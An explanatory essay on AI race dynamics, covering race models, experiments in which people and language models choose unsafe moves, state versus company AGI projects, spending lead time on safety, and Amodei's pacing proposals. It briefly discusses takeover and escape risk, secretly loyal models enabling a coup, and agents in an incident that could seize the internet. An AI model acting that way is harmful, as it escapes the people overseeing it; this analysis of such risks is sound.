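In the Armstrong model, teams choose their precautions only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets them choose again in every round. A safe team pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed v. Teams earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and a team that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

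In a simulated population of 100, the teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, rather than calculate their best choice. A team can always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move.

If the finish is near, the large prize matters far more than the earnings from each round. Two unsafe teams then earn v times as much per round as two safe ones, because they finish sooner, but they keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for them if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

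p > 1 − 1/v

That does not mean safety will spread. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one, v times as fast. That is three times the safe team's share, so safety spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

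p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the teams do better if they all take risks. Above 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. In between, the teams would all be better off safe, but they copy one another and end up unsafe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed in this range. The range widens as the number of teams grows, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

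If the finish is far away, speed matters less and the safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues find conditions in which a regulator should encourage risk-taking, but that advice depends on measuring welfare by the average payoff of the racing teams. Their thresholds for a near finish still hold when a setback also harms rival teams. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so a 30 per cent risk might be worthwhile for the teams but unacceptable to the public.

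### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed it, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players secretly chose either to act safely and move one step or to act unsafely and move 1.5 steps. If both acted safely, each earned 1 unit, and if both acted unsafely, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later one.

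Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and then faced a risk of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk. The winner's chance of losing everything was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had been unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

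In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) then had language models play the same game. The table shows how often players chose the unsafe option. The first row is the prediction of an evolutionary model like Han's, and the figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
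| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

People responded far less to the risk than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in their planned comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The best predictor was the rival's last move. In one regression, a player's odds of acting unsafely were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had acted unsafely.

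The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just played safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, the association was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

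The experiment also cannot test whether a larger lead makes a leader more careful. Leaders in the Armstrong model are ahead because they are more capable, and they can give up part of that advantage for safety. In the experiment, players start level, and the only way to get ahead is to be unsafe more often than the other player. Winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

The models differed widely in how often they were unsafe. Pham and colleagues also tested two Claude models, and over the first five rounds Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human average of 56 per cent, but individual people varied far more than the copies of any one model.

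These results are weak evidence of how an AI system would run a real AI company. Each figure for a model in the table comes from only ten races. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models may also fail to follow the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They do not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people.

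Races did not become steadily more dangerous as the number of players rose from three to five. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this is not a clean test of the theory that more competitors mean more risk.

### Three assumptions behind the formula

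The result that safety equals Δ/e assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the danger ends once a careful leader wins. But the follower may build its own AGI a few months later, or cause a disaster with a weaker system before then. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions count as well. Suppose they count as much as the winner's, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Both states can then end up choosing half as much safety as in the original model, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

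A larger lead might even be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model when states deploy risky technologies. In their model, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up, but a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A hostile follower with little hope of catching up carefully may take the risk of deploying anyway, and the leader's own precautions cannot prevent that.

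In the formula, safety also only reduces capability, and each increase in safety reduces it by the same amount. But some precautions improve a product, so a developer may sacrifice almost no capability by taking the first steps. The last steps could require an extremely large sacrifice, or be impossible if nobody knows how to control the system. If the sacrifice grows steeply with each step, doubling a lead will add much less than double the safety.

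No outcome in the model is worth less than zero. This matters less than it seems to while every team has to race, because only the relative values of outcomes affect a team's choices. Suppose that, compared with winning, losing to a careful rival is 10 units worse and a disaster is 1,000 units worse. Enmity is then 10/1,000, or 0.01, and the team is so cautious that a lead of just 0.01 is enough for it to choose complete safety.

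The assumption matters more if teams could choose not to build AGI. The model does not include that option, so it cannot show that a race leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had entered. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a catastrophe can outweigh the prize. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

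## What changes when states replace companies

If the American and Chinese governments took over the development of AGI, the race would have fewer competitors, and the two governments would probably be more hostile to each other than companies are. Both would keep more secrets and guard their models more closely. Each could order a slowdown at home more easily, and a government that merged its companies could give a single project more chips. Some of these changes would reduce the risk of catastrophe and others would increase it.

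### Fewer competitors, more hostility

A company that loses the race to AGI loses money, but its staff can find other jobs and its investors may own shares in the winner. A government that loses may fear for its country's independence. This suggests that enmity, meaning how bad a competitor considers a rival's safe success compared with a disaster, is higher between states than between companies.

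But states also have more to lose from a disaster. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it came second would lose little more by causing an accident that mainly harmed the public, while a government has to answer for the deaths of its citizens. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that companies may be less safe than state projects partly because they do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause.

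The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how the number of competitors trades off against their hostility. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ, the spread of capability, is 1. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how hostile companies or states are in the model's sense.

| Race | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
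| Five companies | 0.3 | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| Five companies | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two states | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two states | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five state-backed companies | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

For example, when five companies with an enmity of 0.5 know nobody's capability, the risk is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 5), or 60 per cent. Replacing them with two states with the same enmity makes the race much safer. But if the states have an enmity of 1, much of that gain disappears, and almost all of it disappears when everyone's capability is known. If the companies' enmity was only 0.3, replacing them with two states with an enmity of 1 raises the risk in every column.

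Governments could also make the race more hostile without reducing the number of competitors. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the nationalization of AI has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies and export controls, none of which merges companies. If state involvement made five companies as hostile as two enemy states, the risk would be at least 80 per cent. That is an extreme case, since American companies would not become one another's enemies just because their government feared China.

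The model leaves out one benefit of having fewer projects, because it counts only disasters that the winner causes. If every project instead had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41 per cent with five projects and 19 per cent with two.

A race between states also adds the risk of war, because a state that falls behind can launch missiles at its rival and a company cannot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would probably encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and would make them less sure of the balance of power. Both could lead to nuclear war even if nobody lost control of an AI system.

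### Secrecy, security and control at home

Companies reveal much of what their AI can do by selling it. A state project might sell nothing, which would give its rival less to distil but also make it harder for the rival to tell how capable the project's AI is. In the table, two states with an enmity of 0.5 face a 42 per cent risk if they can see each other's capabilities and 56 per cent if they cannot, while at an enmity of 1 the risk is the same either way.

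Secrecy may do more harm than these figures suggest, because in the model no team is ever wrong about its rivals, while real governments often are. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. The project had accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. She recommends keeping the analysts who track rivals separate from the people who build AGI, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

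Belfield expects a national project to be the most secure kind, since a government can impose strict checks on staff, buildings and networks. But a government that took over the companies would also take over their data centres, and Gladstone AI says these may be impossible to secure properly now that they are built.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would have fewer security systems to protect, but would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it had more people and buildings than the companies it replaced, it could even be easier to break into.

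A single project would make it easier to slow down at home. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about domestic competitors. But a law could impose the same threshold on every company, and companies could also agree on limits themselves if they were not afraid of breaking competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that governments create specific ways for companies to cooperate on safety, though neither these measures nor a single project would bind China.

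### What a merger does to the lead

Suppose four equally large American companies merged. The new project would have four times the computing power of any one of them, or two doublings. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, the American lead would grow by 6.5 months, or by about half that if Chinese companies recovered half the gain through distillation. If China then merged four equal companies of its own, the lead would return to its original length.

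Forethought thinks China might well respond this way, and could merge its companies faster. An American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, or produce fewer new ideas because it had no competitors. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

The United States could use a longer lead to slow down later, but it might not. Forethought notes that if the government had merged the companies to beat China, a pause at the crucial moment could be harder to defend politically, however far ahead the merged project was.

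### A central project with brakes

People who favour a central project hope it would improve security and reduce domestic pressure to race. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, though he considered this unlikely on the current path.

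Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does:

- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.
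- A civilian board of technical experts can forbid the project to train a larger model or use one for research.
- One team audits the safety work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
- A separate body follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, including the theft of a model and a coup by people inside the project.
- A national laboratory develops ways to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement.
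- The board limits how much the project can use AI to speed up its own research. If research went 30 times faster, people might have to do at least 30 times as much checking.

The board would have to approve each new stage by more than a simple majority. It would vote before and after the main training run, before staff began using the model, and before the model was given any more access to data or computers. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case. If it could not, the project would stop.

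Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that watertight safety cases for much more capable models may be impossible by the time the project could train them, so pauses are likely. A project that followed her rules would therefore use up much of its lead on safety.

The rules would be only as strong as the board. She suggests modelling it on the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Congress would give the new board the power to say no, which the nuclear board lacks. But a president who wanted to reach AGI before China could still appoint people who shared that goal.

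### Concentrated power and a single point of failure

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development in a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No other Western project would have comparable AI. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because a government's attention is limited, it would probably be more closely involved with one project than with several.

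Moving AGI development from companies to a state project would make a coup easier. A small group inside the project could train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to find out. Checks and balances might help, but Forethought asks what would make a project respect them once it was extremely powerful. The Manhattan Project is a worrying precedent because only a handful of leaders in Congress knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

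A single project would also be a single point of failure. If its alignment method had a hidden flaw, all its models might have that flaw, and no competitor would be looking for mistakes to expose. Thieves who got into its network could take the best AI in the West. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes having different teams pursue different approaches to safety, which would reduce the risk of a shared flaw but not of theft.

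The case for centralising depends heavily on how likely people think a loss of control is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it acknowledges is lower than many estimates. Somebody who put it at 50 per cent might accept a greater danger of dictatorship to avoid such a catastrophe. But centralising would make sense for that reason only if it lowered the risk, and Forethought expects China to race harder in response. It concedes that it could be wrong, especially if China lacks the chips to speed up or if regulation cannot restrain several American companies.

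Forethought also thinks that the design of a central project matters more than whether there is one. For example, a central project could do only the main training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. Or the companies could remain separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. These designs would preserve some competition while removing much of the pressure to skimp on safety.

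### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield compares private and national projects with a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. The table shows which of the three he thinks would do best and worst on each of seven criteria.

| What is wanted | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide acceptance as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
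| Safety of the AI | Allied | National | Private |
| Little harmful racing | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of war | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of misuse by its owners | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield thinks that several democratic governments would be harder to corrupt than one, and could signal peaceful intentions more convincingly. Their combined resources would also give them a clearer lead, and so less reason to hurry. These rankings are his own judgments, and he acknowledges that experts disagree about them. His claim that an allied project would be the least adversarial is particularly doubtful. It would exclude China while combining American companies with the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms that make advanced chips possible, so China might find it more threatening than a purely American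 project.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours a coalition of democracies if the first AGI project might lead to a world government. Under its proposal, the coalition would be temporary, share major benefits with countries outside it and give them credible assurances that they would keep their sovereignty. A project that included every country would leave nobody to race against, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that it would need coordination that may be unprecedented, and that it might become very powerful compared with any one of its members.

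### Letting rivals buy shares

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests giving rivals a stake in the winner instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In one version, any foreign country could own up to perhaps 20 per cent of a single American company. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that have agreed to rules for responsible AI.

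The United States would promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively. To make this promise more believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could even give several countries digital keys that would let them jointly shut down its American data centres if the government broke the promise.

If China owned part of the American company, it would lose less from an American victory, so its enmity should fall. Suppose profits make up half of what a country gains by winning and military security the other half, and China starts with an enmity of 1. A 20 per cent stake would give China a tenth of the full prize if the American company won, which would lower China's enmity to 0.9. In the Armstrong model, a leader that was 0.3 ahead could then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 67 per cent. Even if the prize consisted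 entirely of profits, China's enmity would fall only to 0.8.

These numbers are illustrative, but they fit Bostrom's modest expectations. He thinks shares in the American company would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, but might lead them to race a little less hard. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, a stake might help persuade a rival to step back.

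The plan's biggest weakness is that dividends cannot protect a country from better weapons. The American government could also stop the company from selling its best AI to the countries that owned its shares. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have exempted anyone from the June 2026 export controls.

The government might also break its promise not to seize the company. AGI could bring in enormous profits, and a company that employed few people while putting many others out of work would have few supporters. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and powerful shareholders would defend it. They may deter a government that wants money, but they are less likely to stop one that fears for the country's survival.

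Share ownership would also be very unequal, since the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that an American national project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two distributions using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for shares worldwide and 0.96 for a national project, even if every American had an equal stake in it.

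Bostrom does not say whether there should be one company or several. Several would continue to race each other, while one would concentrate power, although both the company and the government could block its plans. His proposal's main advantage is that it needs no treaty and little new law. It is also closer to reality than when he wrote it, since anyone with access to the American stock market can now buy shares in Anthropic.

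International ownership has not always prevented rivalry. From the 1960s many countries jointly owned Intelsat, a satellite network based in Washington, with votes roughly proportional to their investment. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still built a competing network, Intersputnik.

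## Spending lead time on safety

A developer that is ahead can try to stay as far ahead as possible, or it can give up some of its lead to make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a long lead is valuable partly because it leaves time for safety. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China when AI begins to automate AI research. It could stop for six months to fix an alignment problem and still be well ahead. If it were only two months ahead, the same pause would let China overtake it.

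This argument treats a lead as a safety margin that the leader can use if it needs to. It works better if the leader gained its lead by slowing the follower than by speeding up. Suppose the leader would reach AGI in 36 months and the follower in 43. By rushing, the leader cuts its own time to 30 months, but the follower, which learns from the leader's models, now needs only 40. The lead grows from seven months to ten, but a leader that wants to use all of it for safety must now finish before month 40 instead of month 43.

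Better security and tighter chip controls delay the follower without bringing AGI closer. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic being ahead speeds up the whole field, although it also helps the company influence how carefully its competitors work.

### Plans for a decade, a year or a few months

What a developer can do with its lead depends on how long the lead is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, ordered by how much political will they need and how much time they leave for safety work.

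| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unwilling to slow down | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None |

Under Plan C, the company would spend its lead on alignment and then quickly, perhaps clumsily, hand over the building of later models to AI systems. Under Plan D, the team would do what it could with a small share of the company's computing power. Greenblatt thinks people should focus on making Plans C and D go better, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies very important.

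He estimates the risk of an AI takeover, an extreme form of loss of control, at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Extra time accounts for only part of that difference, and a company that did not care about safety could waste even ten extra years. Plan A also assumes that governments take the danger seriously, invest heavily in safety and control the growth of capabilities.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail a version of Plan A in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, once it was about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in closely guarded data centres and have them spend years on alignment research.

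In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

A long delay also has dangers. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the agreement could collapse, that a secret project could eventually catch up, and that better chips would make dangerous AI easier to train. Meanwhile, the world would still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe and powerful AI might help prevent. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

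### When to use a short lead

A company with a lead of a few months has to decide when to use it. A roadmap published with *AI 2040*, which its authors call a very rough draft, deals with this problem. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises its advice for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead:

1. The company prepares while its models are still too weak to be a major danger.
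2. Once AI has made research labour about three times as productive, the company puts much more effort into containing its models and getting useful safety research out of them.
3. When its models are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research, it stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. It hands over to the AI systems, which then develop their own successors and deal with competitors.

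A company that was seven months ahead might pause for five months and keep the other two. It would need some of its lead after the handover to AI systems, because those systems would also have to work carefully while competitors were catching up.

The main reason to pause so late is that a month of safety research is worth more when capable AI can do much of it. Researchers can also learn more about the systems they are worried about by studying more advanced models. For similar reasons, Amodei supports slowing down now but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous AI.

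But waiting also adds risk, because the company has to work with increasingly dangerous models before it pauses. The roadmap recommends stopping earlier if the company can no longer contain its models, or if its lead is long enough for more than one pause. An early slowdown also uses up little of the lead if the follower depends mainly on stolen models and methods, because the follower then slows down too.

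The plan requires a company to notice when its models reach the right level and then stop just as they become extremely useful. The authors expect real companies to behave much less sensibly. Even if a company follows the plan, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months is too little time to be confident that the models are safe.

A more drastic option is for the leader to stop development for good, let its competitors overtake it and give them whatever it learns about safety. This sacrifice would show governments that it was seriously worried. But the winner might not use the former leader's safety methods, and few chief executives would agree to give up their lead.

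### How long a delay is worth it

A simple formula weighs the danger of moving too soon against the danger of waiting too long. When the leader waits for t months, its expected loss is

(1 − q)·r·(1 + C) + q·[r₀(1 + C) + (1 − r₀)W]

where

- r is the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe if the leader arrives first;
- r₀ is the same chance for the rival;
- q is the chance that the rival arrives first;
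- C is the cost of a catastrophe, on top of losing the benefits of AGI;
- W is the winner's advantage.

Reaching AGI first and safely brings benefits worth 1 and counts as zero loss. A catastrophe destroys those benefits and does further harm C, so the loss is 1 + C. If a rival reaches AGI first and safely, the loss is only W. Waiting lowers r but raises q.

The following inputs are invented. Let C be 1, W be 0.5 and r₀ be 20 per cent. The leader's own risk, r, also starts at 20 per cent and halves every six months. With a three-month delay, r is about 14 per cent and q is 10 per cent, so the expected loss is

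0.9 × 0.141 × 2 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The table gives the results for four delays. The last column is the chance of a catastrophe, whoever arrives first.

| Delay | r | q | Loss if W is 0.5 | Loss if W is 0.1 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.404 | 20% |
| 3 months | 14% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.303 | 15% |
| 6 months | 10% | 35% | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14% |
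| 9 months | 7% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.378 | 16% |

If the winner's advantage is 0.5, three months is the best of these delays. If it is 0.1, losing matters much less to the leader, and six months is slightly better. Nine months is worse than six even for someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, because the rival will probably reach AGI first and its AI is more dangerous than the leader's.

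If waiting does not lower r, no delay is worthwhile in this example, because the leader's AI would remain just as dangerous as the rival's and the leader would become more likely to lose. Waiting could still make sense for a leader that was more reckless than its rival, since the world might then be safer if the rival won.

A short delay can be worthwhile even if it improves safety only slightly. With W at 0.5, a three-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces r from 20 per cent to below about 19 per cent, because it raises the rival's chance of arriving first by only five percentage points. A six-month delay has to reduce r to below about 11 per cent, and a nine-month delay would not be worthwhile even if it made the leader's AI completely safe.

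The results also depend on who else slows down. Suppose the leader's closest competitors are other American companies, and all of them agree to wait six months. If that keeps q at 10 per cent instead of 35, the expected loss falls to 0.26, which is lower than anything the leader can achieve alone.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has proposed that the whole industry slow down in this way. In his first essay, published on 12 September 2026, he called this "pacing", as distinct from a halt. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

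He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do at banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

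Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time to improve day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). But a year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. To get that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or get China to slow down too. Amodei therefore wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

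His second essay, published on 30 November, turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to government agencies or licensed testers, and accept evaluators on their premises. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The law would block a company from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until its safety and security had improved to match.

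The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may extend, before using a new model for capabilities research. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for about 12 per cent of its time as the newest model. A 60-day wait would do so for half of that time, and a 90-day wait for three-quarters. Progress would slow by much less than these proportions, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

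Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. The lead lost is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through post-training while it waits.

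Anthropic had already given up more than that. It held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally during those months, so it may have lost more of its lead in the market than in research.

### Rivals agree and the president refuses

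Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support after the first essay. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators and would not go public before 2027 because of safety concerns. Musk replied only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

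President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the companies' warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks people overstate the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried regulation would make the United States lose to China.

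Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a hostile reaction in China too. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made this reading easier by calling for both cooperation and tighter restrictions on China.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote instead that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He thought slowing down was in their own interest because they would be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

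Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and the formula suggests that a short delay can be worthwhile even if no other company slows down. But a longer delay makes the company much more likely to lose its lead. If it is three months ahead of a less careful competitor, a six-month pause may leave that competitor with the most capable AI. Liability does not solve this problem, because a company that caused a large enough catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and no court could make up for a permanent loss of control.

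### Too weak or self-serving

Some critics think Amodei's proposals would not slow AI enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the second essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

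Yoon's objection is strongest against the waiting periods. A rule that keeps a new model out of research for 90 days delays its contribution to the next model without limiting the size of that contribution. If each generation made research several times faster, progress could keep accelerating despite the wait. The capability thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle could slow progress much more, depending on where lawmakers set them and what evidence they demanded.

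Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that this evidence would be good enough. Nobody knows how to reliably predict the dangers of a future model, so they think regulators who judged models one at a time might approve dangerous ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but also worries about enforcement, because a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed little. He also complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong.

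Other critics suspect that the proposals serve Anthropic's interests. Sacks suggested that the company wanted rules that would make it harder for newer competitors to catch up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it originally meant to start pretraining, or decide when its preparations are good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, and it released two models ten days before the shares began trading. Its share price rose about 16 per cent on the day of the second essay, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

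The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. Evaluators with enough access could check later delays. METR's staff have already worked inside Anthropic, but thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic's lobbying is more damaging to its case. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. In his essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and asks for much stronger powers to block models. Bullock said he would change his mind if Anthropic put serious effort into passing the legislation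 its chief executive describes.

A company can have selfish reasons for making a good proposal. Even if Anthropic benefits from the attention, a delay is useful if and only if it makes AI safer.

### Whether extra months make AI safer

Extra time seems to improve security. During its delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. That number does not show how much the risk fell, since most of the issues may have been minor. Security work can help the leader by making it harder for an AI system to escape and for a rival to steal the model and catch up. In the formula, it could reduce r and slow the rise in q.

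Extra time can also help with alignment failures that people can see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could study how its agents had behaved, change its training and test whether the new models behaved better. Each round takes time, so a developer with a longer lead can complete more rounds before it builds something more dangerous.

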